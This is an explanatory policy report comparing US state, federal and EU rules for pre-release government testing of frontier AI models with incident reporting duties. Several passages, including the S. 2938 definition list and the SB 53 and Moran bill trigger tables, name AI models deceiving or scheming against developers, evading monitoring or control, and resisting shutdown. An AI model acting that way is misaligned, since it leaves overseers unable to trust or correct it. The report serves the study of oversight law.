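# Government testing before release or incident reporting after it in AI legislation

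## The two kinds of duty and where AI law stands

Governments have relied mainly on two legal duties to limit the dangers of highly capable artificial intelligence (AI). A *pre-deployment evaluation mandate* requires a developer to have a model evaluated, by or for a government, before releasing it. An *incident reporting duty* requires a developer to tell an authority about a defined event, such as the theft of a model, within a set time. Both duties fall on the same handful of companies and address much the same harms, and one law can contain both. In early December 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal statute imposing either duty, but three states had enacted reporting laws. The European Union's AI Act required developers both to report incidents and to evaluate their models.

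### Which models and which harms

American bills single out *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose systems, and most identify them by the amount of computation used in training. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, a figure from a US executive order of October 2023. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that most state bills still use it as their reference point. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, but nobody can estimate in advance how dangerous the finished model will be.

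Computing power is only a stand-in for danger, however. The EU drew its line ten times lower, at 10^25, and lets officials designate smaller models one by one. Relying on public estimates, CSIS counted three models above the American line in May 2026 and about fifteen more between the two lines. (The true numbers were probably higher, since developers often disclose too little for an estimate.)

Training adjusts a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so most of these laws and bills treat theft of the weights as a reportable event.

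The harm that American legislators have in mind goes by the name *catastrophic risk*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill that combines audits with reporting, has a typical definition: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

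- The model gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition would presumably exclude a thousand separate small frauds that add up to the same damage. The EU's list of reportable harms is wider and includes violations of fundamental rights and environmental damage.

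### One model from training to update

When a company starts training a model that will cross the threshold, no evaluation mandate applies yet because there is no finished model to evaluate. A law can still impose other duties at this stage. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a vetoed bill better known as SB 1047, would have required developers, before training began, to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. A duty to report incidents can also apply this early, since a thief could steal the weights long before release.

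The next stage is *internal use*, when the company's own staff use the model, for instance to write software. A mandate tied to release does not cover this period, however long it lasts and however capable the model is. SB 1047 would have covered it by requiring an assessment before any use beyond training and evaluation. The California Legislature's later *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) takes a lighter approach, requiring a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

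An evaluation mandate applies at the next step, when the company releases the model, so legislators have to define release carefully. Under the FRONTIER Act, to *deploy* a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Handing it to someone mainly for development or evaluation does not count. Without that exception, sending a model to a government tester would itself be a release.

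After releasing a model, developers add features, let customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or publish its weights, any of which can change what people can do with it. An evaluation mandate therefore needs a rule for when an update counts as a new model. A rule that is too broad would delay routine improvements for testing, while one that is too narrow would let the model in use become increasingly different from the one officials tested. The FRONTIER Act uses the term *substantial modification* for a change in deployment significant enough to call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Incident reporting mostly avoids this problem because the duty is continuous and an incident triggers it regardless of which version of the model is involved.

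Four questions separate the two duties.

| Question | Pre-deployment evaluation mandate | Incident reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The developer, which gives access to the model, and the body that tests it | The developer |
| What triggers the duty? | A planned release or a large update | An event that fits the legal definition |
| Who receives the information? | The testing body | A named authority, such as an attorney general |
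| Must release wait? | Yes | No |

The last row covers two different requirements. A developer may have to wait until officials have had time to test the model, or until they approve it, and only the wait for approval amounts to a license. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) is closer to a license. According to the website Modern Action, no developer could deploy an advanced system without following the rules of an Energy Department evaluation program.

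### Who does the testing

"Testing" in these debates can mean testing by the government, testing by the developer, or an audit by a third party, and the three produce quite different evidence.

In government testing, officials or their contractors examine the model. The main American body for this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. In developer testing, companies test their own models. A law can require this testing, or require the company to disclose the results, without any official examining the model. In a third-party audit, an outside firm often checks the company's conduct rather than examining the model. The annual auditor in SB 1047, for example, would have assessed whether the developer had complied with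 the act and had adequate internal controls.

People have used terms such as "audit" inconsistently for years. Convergence Analysis (2024), a research group that reviewed AI regulation in several jurisdictions, noted that Anthropic used "audits" for deep safety evaluations of models, while a draft British bill used the word for checks on a business's processes. The group also found that many rules left unclear who would carry out an assessment, what it would involve and how much risk was acceptable. Even careful analysts still conflate different kinds of assessment. CSIS counts Illinois as a state that requires third-party model evaluation, but the Illinois auditor checks whether a developer followed required procedures and does not have to test the model. A claim that a law "requires independent testing" is therefore worth checking against the law's text.

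### From the 2023 order to the reporting laws

The first American rule in this area required companies to report test results but did not require the government to run any tests. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It drew on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. Companies developing powerful models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of *red-team* tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The subjects of these tests included biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and whether a model could copy itself.

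Commerce began with a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. That September, it proposed making the survey a standing duty in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have reported confidentially every quarter on their current work and their plans for the next six months, then answered follow-up questions within 30 days. Measured by the four questions, the order belongs to neither type. Developers had to report to Commerce, but training activity triggered the duty even without an incident, and they did not have to delay release.

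The requirement to share test results rested on President Biden's executive order, which President Donald Trump revoked on January 20, 2025, in a long list of rescissions that the Federal Register (2025) published eight days later. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the revocation immediately halted the requirement.

Meanwhile, California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but the bill never became law. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before using or releasing such a model, developers would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill also required them to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the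 tests, and it banned release if the risk was unreasonable. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, including events that only raised the risk of critical harm, so some near misses would have counted.

SB 1047 would have required developers to assess a model's risks themselves before releasing it, but they would not have needed government approval. They would have had up to 30 days after the model's first use or release to send the attorney general a signed statement with their risk assessment. The state could have enforced the law afterward through lawsuits and penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

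State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, argued for acting early. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quoted him as saying, "We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen." After the veto, the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), said the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's place as the industry's global hub. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, for narrower reasons. The *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) criticized the bill for choosing models by size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. It also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

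That objection has some force, but it applies to any law that selects models by computing power, and Newsom signed one exactly a year later. SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold and reserved most of its duties for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators conceded in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models might someday pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The new law's obligations were lighter. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes SB 1047 as the stricter version. SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audit and the ban on releasing a model at unreasonable risk. It kept published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

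Similarly, the first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but this requirement met fierce opposition and was removed before the governor signed the act in December 2025. CSIS compared state bills and concluded that the most demanding proposals had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law. Illinois, which made an audit compulsory in 2026, is a partial exception.

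### The position in December 2026

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, although developers have until 2028 to comply with Illinois's audit requirement. Since August 2026, EU officials have had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on the most capable models.

The US government has tested AI models without a statute that requires it. A June 2026 executive order lets the government seek up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, according to CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access*. Participation is officially voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing or preclearance. That same month, however, the government used export controls to block foreigners' access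 to two Anthropic models, so it has used compulsion even without a testing mandate.

The FRONTIER Act has been in committee in Congress since its introduction on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Much of the argument over it concerns *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the bill's Republican sponsor presented it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Democratic co-author, Representative Lori Trahan, has since been reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws and widen incident reporting. Nearly all the binding American reporting duties for frontier models come from state law, so a federal law that overrode all of them could leave developers with fewer obligations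 than before.

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January, with a Republican still in the White House. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects pressure for frontier safety legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain. The proposals it lists include a federal process for testing models and mandatory incident reports.

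Supporters and critics of the two duties disagree about whether holding back frontier releases for government tests would do more economic damage than the accidents it prevented. They also disagree about whether officials learn more about a model's dangers by examining it before release or by hearing what went wrong in use. Finally, they dispute whether developers are more accountable for their models when officials must examine them first or when companies must disclose their own failures by a deadline.

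## Laws and bills that require government testing before release

A law that has officials test a model before release must also specify what happens if the model does badly. It may let officials only warn the developer, or it may let them stop the release. The strictest version makes the developer wait for approval. American politicians have proposed all three. China already has pre-release rules, although they address a different kind of danger.

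### China's rules for public AI services

China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services apply to services with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization", according to Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (2026). Providers must carry out a security assessment and file with registries managed by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This description suggests that providers do the assessments themselves under state supervision.

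These Chinese rules cover services based on their influence on the public, regardless of how much computing power went into the model. A chatbot built on a modest model could need an assessment, while a far more capable model that a company kept for its own staff presumably would not. Carvao describes the Chinese system as deeply tied to information control and content restrictions, whereas American officials say their testing is for national security and cybersecurity. A service could satisfy rules about content and still help someone build a weapon, so China's experience is only limited evidence of how a mandate aimed at catastrophic risk would work.

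Carvao thinks early review of powerful models is defensible, but risky without clear standards, time limits, a right of appeal and protection from political interference. The American bill with the heaviest fines includes none of these safeguards.

### S. 2938 and the duty to take part

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a resolution approving it. Requiring approval would keep officials from widening the law on their own, but it would also make the threshold slow to correct as developers get more capability out of less computation, a trend noted in the bill.

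The Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Every covered developer would have to take part and, on request, hand over what the program needed. The U.S. Senate text lists the model's underlying code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and detailed information about its training and design. With the weights, officials could remove a model's safeguards and see what it can do without them. The department would also hold copies of some of the industry's most valuable files, and the bill has no rules on how it must protect them.

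These duties can begin well before release. A covered developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run, so the secretary could apparently request data about an unfinished model. The ban on deployment applies only when a developer gives people access to a model outside its own custody, including by publishing the weights, so it does not cover internal use.

Nobody may deploy an advanced system without meeting the duties to take part and supply information. A violation costs at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit, so a company that released a model and did not comply for 90 days would owe at least $90 million.

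The department's testing methods would have to match or exceed the *jailbreaking* techniques (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) it expects in the real world. Its red teams would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated attackers. Where feasible, independent outsiders would make their own classified assessments. The developer would then receive a formal report on the risks and safety measures.

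However, the bill sets no minimum score and gives the secretary no power to forbid a release because of a bad result. Read literally, it would let a developer release a model the day after receiving an alarming report, as long as the developer had supplied everything required and taken part in the tests. Modern Action was right that developers would have to follow the program's rules, but none of the rules in the bill covers how well a model performs on the tests.

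In practice, the department might still be able to delay a release. The bill does not define "participate", and a secretary could argue that a developer who releases a model halfway through testing has not participated. It also does not limit how long the tests may last or how many requests for information the department may make. A developer with an unanswered request is out of compliance, so an official could delay a release by repeatedly requesting more information. The developer could presumably sue under general administrative law, but the bill provides no appeal of its own.

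The rest of the bill supports the narrower reading. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing based on the test results. There would be little reason to recommend licensing requirements if the bill had already created them. The plan would be due about nine months after the deadline for starting the program, which seems short for building a testing operation and learning from it. The department would have to update the plan at least once a year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

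The program would also have to prepare options, including nationalization, for managing *artificial superintelligence*, which the bill defines as AI that can match or exceed human abilities across most tasks, work independently for long periods and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that the sponsors see this attention to extreme scenarios as a strength.

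The sponsors present the bill as a way to gather information. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025) says that developers would submit product information before deployment so that Congress and the public could be better informed. The public probably wouldn't learn much, because the tests are classified and the bill doesn't require the department to publish its results. The developer receives the report, and Congress receives the plan.

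S. 2938 also defines an "adverse AI incident", a term that might suggest a reporting duty. The definition covers:

- loss of control over a system
- a risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group will turn it into a weapon
- a threat to critical infrastructure
- "scheming", meaning that the system deceives its designers or operators
- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets
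- an attempt at any of these

The bill uses this list only to define what the tests cover. They must produce data on how likely a system is to cause such incidents. The bill does not require anyone to report an incident. If a released model escaped its developer's control, the developer could say nothing until the department requested information.

The definition would need to be narrower before it could trigger incident reports. Loss of control includes any behavior contrary to a system's instructions, and chatbots ignore instructions every day. This breadth matters less for a testing program because officials can concentrate on the serious cases. But some of the listed harms are hard to test for before release. Whether a model damages the labor market, for example, depends largely on what employers do with it afterward.

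### Senator Warner's bills

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, published a package of AI bills on July 21, 2026. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead a testing and verification process for AI models. The bill addresses child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, rather than catastrophic risk. It would also bar federal agencies from buying systems capable of producing such images (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). A developer whose model failed would presumably lose its federal customers but could still sell to everyone else.

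Warner put testing for the most advanced models in a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). At least 21 days before putting a frontier model on the market, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it, including the weights and the software needed to run it. According to the law firm King & Spalding's briefing *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), this would be the first federal mandate for pre-release access. Access under the June 2026 executive order is voluntary.

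The bill has no computing threshold. It covers any model that shows, or that someone could modify to show, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A new board at NIST would develop the tests for deciding which capabilities qualify. Its members would come from five federal bodies, including the NSA and the Treasury, and from outside government, including some from AI companies. This approach addresses Governor Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 overlooked small but dangerous models. But it creates uncertainty for developers, who would have to judge whether their model qualified and whether someone else could modify it to qualify.

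The NSA could not reject a model. It would share guidance on matters such as whether foreign governments could use the model for hacking or weapons design, and the developer could decide whether to act on it. King & Spalding notes that the developer could release the model even if the NSA had not finished its tests, and that the bill has no process for resolving disagreements about the results. The 21 days are therefore more like a notice period than a review. That length would probably satisfy IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, since Carvao quotes him as wanting reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks".

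A developer that withheld access would owe at least $100,000 a day, a tenth of the minimum in S. 2938. It would first get a warning and seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. This would be easy for a company that runs the model on its own computers, but a company that had published the weights could not recall copies that others had already downloaded.

Testing could prevent some harm even if the government can't block a release. Warner's bill would let operators of critical infrastructure, and the companies that supply their software, use an NSA facility to test a frontier model on their own systems before its public release. A power company could find out which of its weaknesses the model can exploit and start repairing them. Three weeks is a short time to repair industrial software, but attackers would not yet have the model.

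The bill would also reverse the arrangement in state law by making access for testers mandatory and incident reporting voluntary. Warner's office compares the reporting system to the one in aviation.

On September 24, Warner and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would require companies to test new models for safety and security before releasing them, according to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026). That description suggests the companies would do the testing themselves. Warner planned to seek the Senate's unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, but predicted that it "probably won't happen".

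### The Senate talks on a power to block releases

Neither S. 2938 nor Warner's frontier testing bill would let officials keep a dangerous model off the market. In September 2026, Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were negotiating a bill that might. They had the power to move legislation because Thune was the majority leader and Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, to which the Senate had referred S. 2938. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week.

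Most of what became public about the bill came from unnamed aides and lobbyists. According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, the bill would create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators also aimed to let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge such a decision in federal court.

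Four days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the Commerce secretary might be able to request proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

A power to block a release differs from a requirement for approval mainly in what happens when officials do nothing. With a blocking power, the release goes ahead, so an understaffed agency would let models through without a proper look. With an approval requirement, the model waits, so the same agency would hold up releases. The right to go to court would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but a lawsuit can last for months, and by then competitors may have overtaken the model. Much would depend on whether the developer could sell it in the meantime. The negotiators had not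 settled how much power the government would have. (The FRONTIER Act has an emergency version: WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that the Commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".)

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on September 14 that the negotiators, who had not yet published the bill's text, also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. If developers ran the tests alone, the government would have to rely on evidence from the company that wanted to release a model when deciding whether to block it.

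Warner, who was reviewing the bill, described it differently, objecting in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'* that much of it concerned disclosure after an incident. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back", Warner said. Both accounts can be true, since one bill can contain a blocking power and a reporting duty, but Warner's complaint suggests that the blocking power was a small part of the draft or still only an aim.

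The bill was unlikely to pass in any case. President Trump said on September 14 that existing authorities were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign new rules. The bill would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. Senators then left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) quoted the journalist Rebecca Kern's view that Democrats could push for stronger safeguards in the next Congress instead of accepting concessions negotiated in this one.

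One candidate for that push is an outline published on October 7 by Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee. NIST would write safety standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would verify that developers met the federal safeguards before release. Government and independent experts would also test models continuously. Cantwell chaired the committee from 2021 to 2025, and MeriTalk noted before the midterms that she could return as chair if Democrats won the Senate.

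Some advocates want examination to start even earlier. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition of other organizations called for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". They argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

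### The National AI Charter Act and approval before release

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, has proposed full licensing. Her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), published on October 1, describes a plan that would require every AI company to have a federal charter to do business in the United States, much as national banks must. The proposal was still a framework on November 28, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), although Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* called it a bill.

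The government would license both the company and its riskier products. A company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, while smaller companies would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority. Charters would need renewal every ten years. Each high-risk system would also have to pass safety tests in an isolated government facility and receive federal approval before release. Officials and certified nonprofits could keep testing it after release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

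Jayapal's plan would put the burden of proof on the developer, who would need evidence that a model was safe. Where officials instead have the power to block a model, they need grounds for stopping it. The plan's strictness would depend on the standard of proof. Officials who demanded near certainty might never approve a general-purpose model, because nobody can test all its uses, but approval could become routine if they accepted a good score on a fixed set of tests.

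Jayapal's office argues that AI harms can spread too fast for later enforcement to contain, and that fines neither repair the damage nor deter companies from repeating it. This argument supports acting before release, but it does not by itself justify the charter's other provisions, which would bar companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, and would reserve board seats for a union representative and a public-interest advocate. A legislator who wanted only the tests would have to accept these provisions or remove them.

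Broadband Breakfast notes that the plan does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a retailer that fine-tunes a model for its website would need a charter. Requiring Congress to vote on every large developer could be a greater obstacle, because a developer could lose its right to operate through a legislative deadlock unrelated to safety.

The table compares the four most developed American proposals for government testing of advanced models.

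| Proposal | Who tests? | What do they test for? | How long does it take? | What does a bad result do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | The Energy Department, with independent assessors where feasible | Loss of control, use as a weapon, threats to infrastructure, deception, and harm to civil liberties, competition and labor markets | No limit | The developer receives a report and may still release the model |
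| Secure AI Development Act | The NSA | Security threats, including foreign use for hacking, weapons design or surveillance | Access starts at least 21 days before release | The NSA shares guidance, which the developer may ignore |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune talks | In dispute; possibly government auditors | Catastrophic risks | Unsettled in September 2026 | The government could block release, and the developer could go to court |
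| National AI Charter Act framework | Federal officials, in isolated government facilities | Whether a high-risk system is safe | Until officials approve the system | The developer may not release the system |

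## Laws and bills that require incident reports

Officials who test a model can look for problems themselves, but under an incident reporting duty they depend on the developer to report them, so the details of the duty are important. The seven that matter most are the event that triggers a report, the deadline, the recipient, the required contents, the confidentiality of the report, the follow-up, and the penalty for failing to report. California settled these details in SB 53, and New York did so in the RAISE Act. In June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a different combination for the whole country.

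### From voluntary to mandatory reporting

Several federal proposals in 2024 would have let companies decide whether to report. That June, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) urged Congress to create a voluntary national hub for information about AI failures, accidents and security breaches. It asked whether a company that found a dangerous new ability in its model would announce it, tell the government in confidence or quietly fix the problem. Representative Deborah Ross introduced the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act the same year. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists it among the bills to establish or explore voluntary reporting at NIST.

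Voluntary reporting works only if companies take part. Wei and Heim describe a confidential reporting program for American railroads that was modeled on a successful one in aviation. Only 23 of 800 railroads joined. They expect similar trouble getting AI developers to join, since developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share data about their models.

Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice in the month he vetoed SB 1047. In June 2025, they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which recommended an incident reporting system and argued that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. Three months later, SB 53 made incident reports compulsory. In the bill's findings, the legislature concluded that some developers were not voluntarily disclosing enough.

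Wei and Heim counted only two jurisdictions with incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025: the European Union, whose rules were not yet in operation, and China, where companies must report illegal content. California, New York and Illinois enacted such mandates over the following year.

### What the three texts require

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these events:

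- Someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to elicit such deception does not count.

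California therefore requires developers to report the theft of weights only if somebody gets hurt. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and kept it for its own use, the developer would probably not have to report it to the state. The act's whistleblower chapter has a wider definition that includes property damage from stolen weights, but that definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects.

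New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of an incident. An earlier version tied incidents to much larger harms, such as death or serious injury to 100 people (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

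The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also gives the state more capacity to handle reports. Large developers must pay for a new office within the Department of Financial Services and give it three contacts who can answer its questions. The office may consider requiring further information after an incident. SB 53 imposes no such charge on developers and does not expressly allow California's Office of Emergency Services to demand more detail.

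Moran introduced the federal bill on June 25, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, with no computing threshold set in the bill. Only the developers of those models would have to report.

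The bill's list of reportable events is much longer than California's. It includes theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt, and attempted theft with a credible chance of success. A developer would also have to report a model that tried to evade oversight, deceive its operators or resist shutdown, and would not first have to judge whether this had increased catastrophic risk.

| Part of the duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
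|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Injury from stolen or altered weights, catastrophic harm, injury from loss of control, or deception that raises catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 | Attempts to evade control, theft of weights, dangerous capabilities, some near misses, and anything Commerce adds by regulation |
| Clock | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 7 days at most, and less for an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm |
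| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority, such as the police, for 24-hour reports | Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for 24-hour reports | Secretary of Commerce, who must tell congressional leaders about urgent cases within 48 hours |
| Contents | Date, reason the event qualifies, short description, and any link to internal use | Same as SB 53 | Description, date of discovery, known causes, and implications for security or public safety |
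| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law; anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | Exempt from public records law; anonymized yearly summary from 2028 | Exempt from federal and state disclosure laws; no public summary required |
| Follow-up | The state must review the report; the developer may amend it | Same, and the state may add requirements by rule | The developer must send updates; Commerce may investigate compliance |
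| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, for large developers only | $2 million for each day of a violation |

A large developer that reported an incident 30 days late could owe up to $60 million under Moran's bill, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report in both states, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so.

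Moran's bill would give developers some legal protection when they report incidents. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no federal, state or local agency could use the information to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it. Officials could still use the information to respond to a danger or to punish a failure to report, and they could pursue the underlying misconduct with evidence obtained independently. The state laws contain no such protection, and New York's office must consider passing reports to the attorney general, who enforces that state's act.

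This difference reflects two purposes that are hard to combine, safety learning and accountability. Wei and Heim reviewed nine industries and found that few reporting systems served both, because the threat of punishment discourages candor. In a press release from his office, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, quoted by PYMNTS, Rep. Nathaniel Moran said that AI should flourish, but "not without accountability". The bill's immunity provisions better fit another aim in the release, which is for the government to learn when something goes wrong.

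A developer might have to file the same report several times. California and New York may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to their own or stricter, though the developer would still have to send New York a copy of each report. The seven-day limit in Moran's bill is shorter than California's limit but longer than New York's, so California could accept it more easily. If the federal rule did not qualify, the developer would have to follow both the federal and state rules, because the bill does not override state reporting laws.

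### Actual harm or near misses

Most of California's triggers require that someone has already been harmed. That keeps the number of reports low, but it excludes most of the events officials could learn from. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow the same pattern. If they do, a law limited to injuries would capture only a small fraction of them.

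Moran's bill covers near misses but defines them narrowly. The incident must have been reasonably likely, it must have threatened serious harm, and it must have been prevented only by something unrelated to the developer's own safeguards. For example, a developer would have to report that its model gave someone usable instructions for a biological weapon if the person failed only because they lacked laboratory skills. It would not have to report a case in which its own filter blocked the instructions at the last moment.

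The exclusion is understandable, because filters stop misuse constantly and a report on every blocked request would be useless. But officials would not hear about safeguards that barely worked. The developer would also have to judge whether its own safeguards had prevented harm, and it would have an interest in concluding that they had.

Other gaps concern how incidents add up. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, summarize a comparison of SB 53 and the EU AI Act by Gomez and colleagues. Neither law had a way to combine related incidents that were individually too small to report, or to treat a case as more urgent because the harm would be irreversible. Gomez and colleagues also found no duty to report near misses in either law. That is slightly too strong for California, since a model's deception of its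 developer can be reportable before anyone is hurt. (The pending FRONTIER Act goes further, with three of its four triggers requiring no harm, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.)

### Fixed thresholds or judgment

A fixed threshold, such as 50 deaths or serious injuries, can be hard to apply early on, when nobody knows how many victims there will be. Serious incidents that fall just below it may also go unreported. If terrorists used a model's help to make a chemical weapon that killed 40 people, the developer could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialized and that it owed California no report.

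Leaving more to judgment avoids that result but lets a reluctant company argue that it need not report. California's law does not define a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, so the developer decides first whether its model's deception was serious enough to report. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers exploited unclear federal rules by denying that defects existed or that they were related to safety. One carmaker later recalled vehicles for the problems it had disputed.

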